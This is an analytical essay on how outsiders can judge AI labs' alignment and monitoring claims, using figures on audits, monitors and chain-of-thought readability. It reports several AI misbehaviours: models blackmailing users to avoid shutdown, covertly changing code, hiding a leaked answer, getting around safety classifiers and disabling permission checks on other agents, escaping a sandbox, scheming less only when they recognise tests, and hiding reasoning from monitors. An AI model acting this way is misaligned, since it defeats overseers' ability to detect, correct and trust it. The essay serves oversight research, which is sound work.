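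A company that holds a model back can also be sincere but mistaken about the risk. Many critics called OpenAI overcautious for delaying the release of the full GPT-2, according to Digital Citizen's *What Is Anthropic's Claude Mythos* (2026). If they were right, the decision may still have shown that OpenAI cared about safety, but it would have been weaker evidence that OpenAI could judge a risk accurately.

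A company does not always decide alone who can use its model. In late June, Anthropic restored certain organisations' access to Mythos after the US government gave permission (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). When a company needs permission to provide access, outsiders should not treat the whole restriction as evidence of the company's character.

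OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is also hard to interpret, because the company was under public scrutiny over the Hugging Face break-in and had just halted training of some of its most advanced models. Even a company that cared only about its image might have hesitated at that point to launch a model that its own tests had found deceptive. The test results may well have caused the decision, but observers still cannot tell whether OpenAI was more worried about harm or about embarrassment.

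### From restraint to candour

Even if withholding a model shows that a company is sincere, its statements about alignment may still be wrong, as Anthropic's risk rating was when the company did not know that filters were off on its feedback platforms. If a sincere company's alignment statements are accurate 80 per cent of the time and an image-driven company's 60 per cent, an observer who thinks the company equally likely to be either should give a statement a 70 per cent chance of being accurate. Raising the probability of sincerity to 75 per cent raises that chance only to 75 per cent. With the weaker signal, it rises to about 71 per cent.

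Release decisions are also much easier to see than omissions from a report. Customers notice when they cannot buy a model, and journalists write about it, but hardly anyone outside the company will notice a missing alignment test. A company concerned with its reputation therefore has a reason to be strict about release and selective in its reports. Selective reporting becomes even easier if readers admire the company's restraint and check its reports less carefully as a result.

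The 2026 cases offer some evidence that restraint and candour go together, which counts in the companies' favour. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* (2026) notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card with the restricted Mythos Preview. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra initially resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

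Readers still need to check each claim. OpenAI introduced Astra in *GPT-6 Astra* as the world's "most intelligent and aligned model". Mint reported that the UK AI Security Institute later found Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software supply chains in simulations. OpenAI and the institute used different tests, so Astra could have improved in most respects and become worse in this one. But a customer who accepted the general claim because OpenAI had been careful about cyber functions would not have expected the institute's result.

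### Fewer users, fewer checks

Restricting a model leaves fewer people able to check its developer's claims. Anyone with an account can test a generally available model, but Anthropic controlled access under Project Glasswing, which it announced with 11 other organisations. Even CISA, the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, reportedly did not have access in the early weeks. The partners also had a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic, because their access depended on it.

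Holding a model back matters less for claims about its abilities, because outsiders can sometimes check the results without using the model. If Anthropic reports a flaw in Firefox, engineers at Mozilla, which makes the browser, can confirm the flaw and fix it. A Mozilla engineer said that Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as many vulnerabilities as Mythos 5.1 in comparable scans.

Claims about a model's behaviour are harder to check from outside. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment for running software, and tested whether they would use credentials or files outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5. An outsider would need both the models and the scenarios to repeat the experiment.

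Testing Fable 5.2 cannot fully replace access to Mythos 5.2, although the two again share one model. According to Help Net Security, when Fable's filters block a request, Anthropic answers with Opus 4.8 if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 if it concerns biology. Someone who asks Fable to write an attack may therefore end up testing a different model. The public can't test GPT-6.1 Astra at all, so even OpenAI's reasons for shelving it are self-reported.

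Developers can compensate by giving independent evaluators access before release. The UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design all tested the model behind Mythos 5.2. Wider access can help attackers, so a developer may reasonably prefer a few expert testers to a general release. But restrictions can also hinder defenders. The Vanguard USA reported that some security researchers complained that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

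### Use inside the company

Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants its models to be safe whether it keeps them internal or releases them to users, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships. This suggests that a model could fail OpenAI's standard for release and still meet the one for internal use. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra kept it from customers, but did not in itself stop OpenAI's staff from using it.

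Restricting release works best against customers who would misuse a model. It does much less to stop a model from taking harmful actions on its own, which OpenAI treats as a risk in internal development as well as in public use. Inside the company, a model may also have access to systems that customers cannot reach. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), presenter Rob Wiblin explains that agents usually work with the permissions of the employee who runs them, including permission to start computing jobs. METR's assessment of internal agents at four companies addressed this risk directly, which a test of the public product would not do.

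Public releases can also lag behind the models a lab uses internally. In November, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the estimate concerned an unreleased system called Model 4, while the newly released Mythos 5.2 was a variant of Model 3. METR had tested an early version of Model 3 that was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Someone who knew only the released model would have underestimated what Anthropic's staff could already use.

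To judge the risk from internal use, an outsider needs to know when staff first used a model, which systems it could reach and what tests it had passed by then. OpenAI has said, as Infobae reported, that before it expanded internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra in Codex, it evaluated the model's behaviour, improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that monitors models' tasks and can stop them. Staff may have used the model before these measures were in place.

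## Alignment claims: what they assert and what evidence could support them

When a laboratory says that a model is well aligned, it may be making any of three claims. A test claim is that the model behaved well in the laboratory's tests. A disposition claim is that the model tends to behave well, including in situations nobody has tested. A risk claim is that serious harm from the model's misbehaviour is unlikely.

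Suppose a lorry driver completes an hour's driving test without a mistake. The examiner can report that result, which is a test claim. An employer who expects her to drive as carefully at night, with nobody beside her, relies on a disposition claim. Her insurer wants a risk claim about how likely she is to injure someone this year, and that likelihood depends on the lorry, the roads and the brakes as well as on her habits.

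In April 2026, Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, "by a significant margin", but also judged that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any of them, according to *Section 4a*, a summary of part of the model's system card. Both can be true, because a more capable model can do more damage on the rare occasions when it misbehaves.

A badly disposed model might also pose little risk if it were too weak to do much harm or if the safeguards around it held. Some of the eight claims in Anthropic's August risk report concern these conditions. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that mitigation of a catastrophe is "somewhat likely" even if a model has pervasive misalignment unknown to the company.

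### What Anthropic and OpenAI claimed in September 2026

Mowshowitz (thezvi) reports in *Claude Opus 5* that in July Anthropic rated the alignment risk of Opus 5 as "very low", though higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. In the system card for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", one step worse.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best scores of any model so far on the company's main alignment test, and was much less likely than other recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to go beyond its assigned limits.

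Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" before it released Opus 5.5, in the card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty about its own estimate after the disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The Opus 5.5 card states that the risk "remains" low. Someone who compares only the two Opus cards could mistake the higher rating for a sign that the newer model behaves worse.

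A risk rating given in words is hard to prove wrong. A year without a catastrophe is consistent with a risk of one in a hundred or one in a million, so readers have to judge a risk claim by the argument for it.

OpenAI's safety overview for Astra contains no rating of the remaining risk. OpenAI's statement that Astra is "better aligned than GPT‑5.6 Sol" is a disposition claim, and its evidence for this comes from tests: a new suite of alignment evaluations, the simulation with Codex tasks, and trials in realistic browsing and office environments. In those trials, Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions, lose data or get around controls.

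This kind of comparison is easier to check than a risk rating, since anyone with both models and the tests could repeat it. But if Astra produces half as many flags per task as Sol and staff give it twice as many tasks, the number of flagged incidents stays the same. Each incident could also be more serious, because Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated Critical for cybersecurity.

Comparing each model with earlier ones can establish that it is about as safe as they were, but this shows the level of risk only if somebody has measured that level for at least one of the models. In July, Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reported no evidence that Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the models Apollo compared it with, which included recent OpenAI models. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals the developer did not intend. Small increases in risk, none of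 them "substantial", could also add up over a series of such comparisons.

OpenAI describes alignment as "the primary lever" for preventing misaligned behaviour, with monitoring as an additional layer. The claim about how its models are disposed to behave is therefore important to its case for safety, but test results alone can't establish that claim.

### How laboratories produce the evidence

In a behavioural test, researchers put a model in a situation, often with simulated emails, files and tools, and record what it does. In one set of experiments, models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. A follow-up report by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues described four more failures in high-stakes simulations. AI agents covertly changed code, helped users commit fraud, coached whistleblowers, and mislabelled transcripts to influence later outcomes. Such a case proves that a model can behave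 badly under some conditions. It doesn't show how often the model does so in ordinary use, because researchers look for situations that provoke failures.

Writing and scoring these tests by hand is slow, so Anthropic automates much of the work. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, a summary of the method the company used for Mythos Preview, describes the procedure:

1. People write short descriptions of scenarios, about 1,150 in all.
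2. An investigator model plays out each scenario with the model under test. It can write the instructions, play the user, invent the results of tools, and rewind the conversation to try another approach.
3. A separate judge model scores the behaviour on about 30 dimensions, which cover safety, honesty and character among other things.

The audit of Mythos Preview took 2,300 sessions. Franzen (2026) reports in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* that the audit of Opus 5.5 covered roughly 2,000 scenarios.

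An automated audit can cover far more situations than a team of researchers could, but it catches only the misbehaviour that the judge model recognises. If the judge and the tested model learned the same mistaken idea of honesty, the judge will rate a dishonest answer as honest. An overall score can also hide a mixed result. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 on misaligned behaviour overall. It was more likely to accept a claim of authorisation that it could not check, but less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A bank and a hospital might rank the two models differently, depending on which of these behaviours matters most to them.

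Researchers can also look inside a model for "features", patterns of activity that they have linked to particular concepts. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* describes a case in which an earlier version of Mythos Preview accidentally saw an answer it was not supposed to have, submitted it, and widened its stated margin of error so that the result would look less suspicious. Features linked to avoiding suspicion and rationalising theft were active as it did so. This helps to distinguish a cover-up from a mistake, which the model's answer alone might not do. Anthropic did not observe the behaviour in the final version, and was "fairly confident" that the model was trying to complete its task by unwanted means rather than pursuing a hidden goal. However, a feature's label is the researchers' interpretation, and a model could have a harmful tendency for which nobody has found a feature.

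A laboratory can review a model's training to look for the causes of bad behaviour. During reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives a score, and behaviour that scores well becomes more likely. If a faulty scoring program gives full marks to a model that deletes the failing tests instead of fixing the code, the model learns to delete tests. In its review of Mythos 5.1's training, Anthropic searched for such cheating, lying, and passages where the model wrote about how it expected to be graded.

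When Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Mythos 5.1 in real work, it found the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, and sometimes overstating what the user had authorised. In very rare cases, the model started other agents with their permission checks disabled. Anthropic put these cases at fewer than 0.01 per cent of monitored completions and judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task. A rate just below 0.01 per cent would still mean nearly 1,000 cases in ten million completions, and the figure includes only cases that Anthropic monitored and recognised.

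Several kinds of evidence together can support a stronger conclusion than any one of them alone, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. Anthropic's August report relies on this when it calls unknown severe misalignment "very unlikely", because each supporting claim is weaker on its own. For example, the company considers it only "somewhat unlikely" that the particular training of these models produced such misalignment.

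Suppose an observer initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is severely misaligned. An aligned model would always pass a certain check, and a misaligned one would pass it 20 per cent of the time. After one pass, the probability of misalignment falls to 0.02/(0.02 + 0.90), or about 2.2 per cent. After a pass on a second, independent check of the same quality, it falls to about 0.4 per cent. But if a misaligned model that gets through the first check always gets through the second by the same trick, the probability stays at 2.2 per cent after the second pass.

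Outside readers have questioned whether Anthropic's evidence fully supports its conclusions. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* praises the card's thoroughness but argues that some of its reassurances go further than its methods justify. It does not claim that the model is unsafe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* points to two gaps in the support for the August report's claim that known misalignment would do little harm. Deliberate underperformance is inherently hard to detect, and when Anthropic published the report it had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the UK AI Security Institute's incident with Mythos 5.

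### What a clean test result proves

Even a perfect score leaves room for many failures, and statisticians have a simple way to estimate how many. Let *p* be the probability that a model fails in a single run. If the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failure in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this probability to 5 per cent:

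(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 3,000 independent runs without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or about 0.1 per cent.

If the true failure rate were above 0.1 per cent, fewer than one in twenty series of 3,000 test runs would come out clean. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but 3,000 clean runs can't establish that. A rate of 0.1 per cent would produce about 1,000 failures in a million runs, and a widely used model can easily do a million tasks. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million, a laboratory would need about three million clean runs.

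The rule also assumes that the judge catches every failure. If the judge misses half of them, the upper bound doubles to 0.2 per cent. Sessions that share a scenario also aren't fully independent. If all 2,300 sessions in the audit of Mythos Preview had been clean, the rule would have given a bound of about 0.13 per cent. But they came from about 1,150 scenarios, so if two sessions with the same scenario nearly always end the same way, the bound would be closer to 0.26 per cent.

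A laboratory knows more about a model than its test results show. It may have years of experience with similar models and detailed records of how it trained this one, which is why Anthropic's argument includes such evidence. But the conclusion then rests partly on the company's judgment about how similar the models are, and an outsider needs to see the reasons for that judgment.

A model may also misbehave rarely on purpose. One that misbehaved in one of every 10,000 runs would have about a 74 per cent chance of completing 3,000 runs without doing so. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on the models' ability to take an action intentionally but very rarely.

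### Models that recognise tests

The rule of three applies to random samples, and tests are not a random sample of real use. Staff choose the scenarios, the sessions are often shorter than real projects, and the most dangerous situations may be ones that nobody has imagined. Laboratories can reduce this problem. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents, but acknowledged that its testing "still has limits".

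If a model can tell that it is in a test, adding more tests of the same kind does not help. Such a model might misbehave in 1 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises every test, three million test runs will produce no failures, and the rule of three will give an upper bound on the failure rate of one in a million, when the rate in real tasks is 10,000 times higher.

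OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, found evidence of this problem in September 2025. They trained two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, to resist incentives to break rules secretly. They then tested the models with 26 evaluations that differed from the training, in settings including software engineering, corporate work and strategic games. Apollo Research reports that the rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

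Some of this apparent thirtyfold improvement in alignment may have been better behaviour in tests only, and the experiment doesn't show how much. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that the models often wrote in their reasoning that they were being tested, and that the researchers showed this awareness was a cause of the lower scheming rates.

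The researchers could notice the models' awareness of being tested because the models wrote it down. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* states that the field is "unprepared" for models that recognise tests and training but whose reasoning people can't read. A reply to *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming*, a post about the same study, adds that covert actions are a very easy part of the problem. A model could put off subversion until after training and testing, leaving no bad action to detect or train against.

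The same difficulty arises with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that when Anthropic's researchers tried suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly. The modest size of the increase is somewhat reassuring, but suppression may not remove every way a model represents that it is being tested.

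Astra was more likely than earlier OpenAI models to change its written reasoning when it recognised that someone was grading it, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Transformer quotes OpenAI's conclusion that Astra's control over its chain of thought "reduces the trustworthiness of CoT for detecting model alignment". This makes it harder to find out whether Astra does well on tests because it recognises them.

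A model that recognises a test does not necessarily have bad intentions. Office workers also behave differently when they know that a fire alarm is a drill. Tests can also overstate misbehaviour, if a model breaks a rule in a simulation because it believes that nothing there is real. The 2025 experiment is worrying because it found that the models schemed less when they thought they were in a test.

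A laboratory can make its tests harder for a model to detect by building them from real work, as OpenAI did with its internal Codex tasks. It can also examine records of real use, where the model had fewer cues that it was being tested.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

Tests designed by another company can reveal faults that the developer's own tests miss. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety and misalignment evaluations on the other's models. OpenAI (2025) published its results that August and called the exercise the first of its kind.

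Anthropic tested the models in difficult or high-stakes simulated situations, often with long conversations and with some safeguards switched off. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* reports that Anthropic found no egregious misalignment in any model. OpenAI's o3 did better than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most dimensions, but GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved more worryingly than comparable Claude models, especially in cooperating with harmful requests.

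The result for o3 adds to the exercise's credibility, since Anthropic had no commercial reason to publish that a competitor's model was better aligned than its own. Rivals are also useful testers because they have the skill to design good tests and an interest in finding faults. A model whose developer has spent months correcting its failures on in-house tests may be good at those tests in particular, whereas a rival's tests are new to it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic's view that no single team can explore all the productive ideas for evaluations.

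However, two companies that test each other's models have reasons to be gentle, because each knows that the other will publish next. The exercise also produced only test claims. It could show that o3 had behaved better than Opus 4 in Anthropic's simulations, but not how o3 behaved inside OpenAI or whether its training had rewarded deception. One good comparison settles little about a model. In the study that Apollo and OpenAI published the following month, o3 took covert actions in 13 per cent of runs before the special training.

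### The four claims that Apollo set out to assess

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo and three other outside assessors. According to Mowshowitz, six people from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and publish two reports, from which OpenAI may request redactions. The team will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion, and whether the safeguards would detect it. Apollo has divided the question into four claims, and each needs different evidence.

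Apollo's claim about training is that it "did not incentivize subversion". Assessors can test this by searching the training tasks for cases where a model would have scored higher by deceiving the scoring program or disabling a check. They can then see whether models did so, and whether they did so more often in later checkpoints. OpenAI has agreed to provide checkpoints, relevant training data and records of its interventions in training. A task that repeatedly rewarded a model for hiding a failure would refute the claim, especially if the model later hid failures elsewhere.

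The rule of three works better here than for tests, because assessors can draw recorded episodes at random from the real training run. If they read 3,000 episodes and find no reward for subversion, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that such rewards occurred in less than about 0.1 per cent of episodes, provided they would have recognised one. In a run of 100 million episodes, there could still be nearly 100,000 of them. Assessors should therefore combine a random sample with a targeted search of the tasks where cheating would have been easiest.

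Apollo's claim about testing is that strong evaluations and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour, do not elicit subversion. One reproducible case of subversion would refute it, once assessors have ruled out that the model misunderstood its instructions. To support the claim, they have to show that the evaluations are strong. They could secretly train some models to subvert their developers and see how many the evaluations detect. A clean result for the real model is meaningful evidence against subversion if the evaluations detect 19 out of 20 of these models, but very weak evidence if they detect only five. It would also help to repeat the tests while suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness.

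The claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use is about past behavior. Assessors need to know what share of internal sessions OpenAI recorded and what share of attempts its monitors catch. They can measure the monitors' detection rate by planting staged attempts in the logs, and they should also read a random sample of unflagged sessions. A single confirmed attempt would refute the claim, but the assessors have to decide beforehand what counts as one. Mythos 5.1, for example, got around a safety classifier at Anthropic to finish a user's task, but in Anthropic's view it was not pursuing a goal of its own. If Apollo counted only attempts with a hidden goal, OpenAI could pass despite many such incidents.

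Finally, Apollo will assess whether the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Experiments would support this claim if monitors, without being told where to look, found the reasoning that led models to subvert a safeguard. Cases of sabotage that leave no trace would count against it, and OpenAI's tests of Astra have already produced some. OpenAI points out that these come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of the model hiding reasoning within ordinary text. It concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Apollo's claim might therefore still hold for subversion that takes long and complicated planning.

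Detectability also matters for the claims about testing and internal use. If models can plan subversion without leaving readable traces, an assessor learns less from finding none in the tests or logs. The claim about training incentives is less affected, because an assessor can see from the code and the scores whether a scoring program rewards cheating, whatever the model wrote.

### METR's proposal for alignment assessments

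In October 2026, METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment, unlike Apollo's assessment, which starts from four claims about subversion. Such a survey could reveal problems that nobody had thought to state as a claim. METR asked to analyse incidents inside the companies and gave the Hugging Face break-in as its example.

METR's first assessment at OpenAI is narrower in scope. It will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities, sample checkpoints and training episodes, and read the monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this scope is "less expansive" than METR proposed. They have agreed only provisionally on a broader study of OpenAI's monitors.

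Even so, an assessment of this kind can measure things that a laboratory's own tests can't. If METR read 2,000 randomly chosen episodes and found 20 in which the model deceived the scoring program, and OpenAI's monitors had flagged only five of those, METR could estimate that about 1 per cent of episodes in the run contained such deception and that the monitors missed roughly three-quarters of those episodes. OpenAI could then correct the training and improve the monitors. The estimates would still cover only one run, and only misbehaviour that METR's staff could recognise.

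METR says that even the assessments it proposes would not give assurance of safety. A survey of misalignment can show that a laboratory's claim about its model's disposition is false, or that its tests missed a common fault. Even after a clean survey, a claim of low risk would still require evidence of what the model could do if it misbehaved and whether anyone would stop it in time.

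## Monitoring claims: coverage, detection and response

A laboratory that says "we monitor our models" may stop nearly every harmful act or almost none. To stop a harmful act, the laboratory has to record it, a monitor has to check the record and flag the act, somebody has to review the flag and recognise the problem, and someone has to intervene before the damage is done.

Coverage is the share of harmful acts that the monitor gets to check. Detection is the share of those that it flags, and review is the share of these flags that a person examines and judges correctly. Multiplying the three gives the share of harmful acts that the laboratory catches:

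caught = coverage × detection × review

With 95 per cent coverage, 80 per cent detection and 90 per cent review, the laboratory catches only about 68 per cent of harmful acts (0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.684), although each rate seems high on its own. If staff then intervene in time in three out of four of the cases caught, monitoring prevents only about 51 per cent of the harm.

Coverage in this formula means the share of harmful acts that fall within monitored activity, but companies can usually report only the share of their activity that they monitor. The two shares can differ greatly. If half of all harmful acts happen in the 5 per cent of activity that nobody monitors, the laboratory catches 0.50 × 0.80 × 0.90, or 36 per cent, of harmful acts.

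In March 2026, less than 0.1 per cent of the activity of OpenAI's internal coding agents fell outside its monitoring, according to *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks*. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The incident began in internal cybersecurity evaluations, where OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour, as Diario TI's *OpenAI* reports. The March figure could be accurate and still give no reassurance about those evaluations.

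### The burden of false alarms

Suppose a laboratory's models take a million actions in a week, and ten of them are harmful. A monitor with 95 per cent coverage checks 950,000 actions, including 9.5 harmful ones on average. If it flags 80 per cent of the harmful actions it checks, it catches 7.6. If it also raises one false alarm per thousand actions checked, it produces about 950 false flags. Reviewers then have to find seven or eight harmful actions among more than 950 flags.

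At ten minutes per flag, this takes about 160 hours, a week's work for four people. Someone who has just dismissed a hundred false alarms may well dismiss the next flag too, even if it is real. False alarms can therefore reduce the review figure in the formula.

A second, more careful monitor can reduce reviewers' workload. If it re-examines every flag, keeps 90 per cent of the real ones and dismisses 95 per cent of the false ones, about seven real flags and 48 false ones remain. Reviewers then find one real case in every eight flags, but overall detection falls from 80 to 72 per cent.

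OpenAI described a multi-stage monitoring system on 29 October. Lightweight classifiers first scan the model's activations for worrying patterns. A reviewer model then reads the recent conversation, reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs any case that still looks suspicious. For sensitive workloads, another automated step compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person.

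According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*, the classifiers in the first layer are deliberately oversensitive, and OpenAI also passes on a random 5 per cent of the activity they clear to estimate how much they miss. If the later layers found two real cases in that sample, the classifiers had probably missed about 40. Activity from frontier reinforcement learning and from staff's use of Codex skips the classifiers and goes straight to the reviewer model.

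OpenAI also sorts flags by severity, from 0 to 4. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results from a Codex simulation comparing Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra drew flags at severity 1 or 2 in 13.62 per cent of 54,218 tasks, or about 7,400, but only 34 flags at severity 3 or above. A small team could read all 34 closely. But if the monitor grades a serious act as minor, it may be a long time before a human reads it.

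### What OpenAI publishes about its monitoring

OpenAI gives the most detail about coverage. In September it said that its internal monitoring covered all of Astra's tool use, including training runs and evaluations. Diario TI reports that by late October the same rule applied to every model at least as capable as Astra. For weaker models that OpenAI still ranks above GPT-5.5 Thinking, the company claimed to monitor "most" workloads, which could mean 55 per cent or 99 per cent.

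The company has also published response times for one real incident. In September, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and reached the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged this within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later. That is fast enough to stop an intrusion that takes hours, but an agent that acts every ten seconds can take more than a hundred actions in those 18 minutes, and it may need only one to delete a database.

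According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said in March that it had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 conversations drew alerts of moderate severity, many of them during deliberate tests, and no real conversation reached the highest level. Such counts are easy to misread because the number of true flags depends on both how many harmful acts occur and what share of them the monitor detects. Twenty true flags could come from 25 harmful acts and a monitor that detects 80 per cent of them, or from 200 harmful acts and a monitor that detects 10 per cent.

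Figures for the other parts of the claim are much harder to find. OpenAI publishes detection rates from artificial tests, but no company can simply count the harmful acts that its monitors missed in real use. OpenAI's statements about coverage and response times also don't include how many false alarms its staff handle or what share of alerts they read properly.

### How readable a model's reasoning is

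A monitor can detect that a model has deleted a database from its actions alone, but often needs the model's chain of thought to determine whether it failed a test deliberately. OpenAI therefore measures "monitorability", the extent to which a monitor can determine from the available evidence what a model did and why.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three kinds of test. In an intervention test, researchers make a change, such as adding a hint to a question, and the monitor has to determine whether it influenced the answer. A process test uses problems with few valid solutions, such as a proof that requires a certain theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict whether the model's work has some property that the researchers can check independently, such as containing code that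 cheats.

They summarise the results with g-mean², the share of positive cases that the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases that it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of cheating and clears 90 per cent of honest work scores 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

This score is useful for comparing models, but it barely reflects the burden of false alarms. A monitor that catches 80 per cent of harmful acts scores 0.799 if it wrongly flags one harmless act in a thousand, and 0.792 if it wrongly flags one in a hundred. In the example of a million acts, the number of false flags would rise from about 950 to about 9,500.

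On these tests, OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in the monitorability of Astra's chain of thought compared with earlier models. Astra tends to write less reasoning, sometimes almost none, and often leaves out the evidence that a monitor needs. The gap mostly closes when Astra writes more, though not in every test. Monitors given only actions did better with Astra than with Sol, but monitors given everything, the kind OpenAI uses in practice, generally did worse.

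This affects how readers should interpret Astra's better alignment results. In the Codex simulation, Astra drew 34 serious flags, 53 per cent fewer than Sol's 73. OpenAI identified misaligned behaviour by judging the models' chains of thought. If the monitor caught 80 per cent of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 60 per cent of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 for Sol and 57 for Astra, a difference of 38 per cent. Detection could explain the whole difference only if the monitor caught Astra's serious misbehaviour at less than half the rate it caught Sol's. Astra has therefore probably improved on Sol, but perhaps by less than 53 per cent.

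OpenAI also reports "controllability", which is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its reasoning. In one test, the model must answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning text probably can't disguise it either. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3 per cent of the time when OpenAI introduced the measure in March. Six months later, Astra succeeded in 60.9 per cent of cases and Sol in 16.1 per cent. The March figure is for longer reasoning, which is harder to control, so only the scores of Astra and Sol are directly comparable.

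The UK AI Security Institute ran a similar test and also found a large increase, from 48 per cent for Sol to 93 per cent for Astra. It did not test whether Astra actually escapes monitoring, and it made no claim about how well the model can be monitored overall.

### Keeping the reasoning away from graders

Rewarding a model for how its reasoning looks can make that reasoning less readable. If the automated grader in reinforcement learning reads the chain of thought and deducts points for any plan to cheat, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not writing the plan down. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising such thoughts did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led models to hide their intentions. OpenAI therefore aims not to show the chain of thought to its graders during training.

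An auditor with the training code could check this by listing what each grader receives. The check would be worthwhile even if everyone at the company intends to follow the rule. OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally scored the reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

OpenAI is "fairly confident" that no significant pressure of this kind acted directly on Astra's chain of thought. But Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened with earlier models. Hiding the reasoning from graders may remove one cause of unreadable reasoning, but others remain. OpenAI found that controllability rose along with Astra's ability to solve problems without writing any reasoning, and it doubted that architectural changes caused the rise.

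A later OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra apparently gave architecture a larger role. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers attributed the loss of transparency partly to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power. The two accounts may be compatible, because the system card discusses control over reasoning and the study covers transparency more broadly. Somewhat reassuringly, the study also found that in certain tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

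Cost makes the problem harder to fix. A smaller model that reasons at length can sometimes match a larger one that writes little, and it is easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. A company that chooses the larger model to save money may weaken its monitoring without changing the monitor.

OpenAI has promised not to accept a loss of monitoring "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to demonstrate alignment. Gizmodo pointed out that the company did not explain how it might define that limit. If OpenAI published a minimum monitorability score and the test that produces it, outsiders could see whether the next model scored below the minimum.

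### The figures OpenAI released in November 2026

On 22 November, OpenAI published years of internal data on perplexity and connected it with monitoring. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that the developer held out of the training data, not how readable the model's reasoning is.

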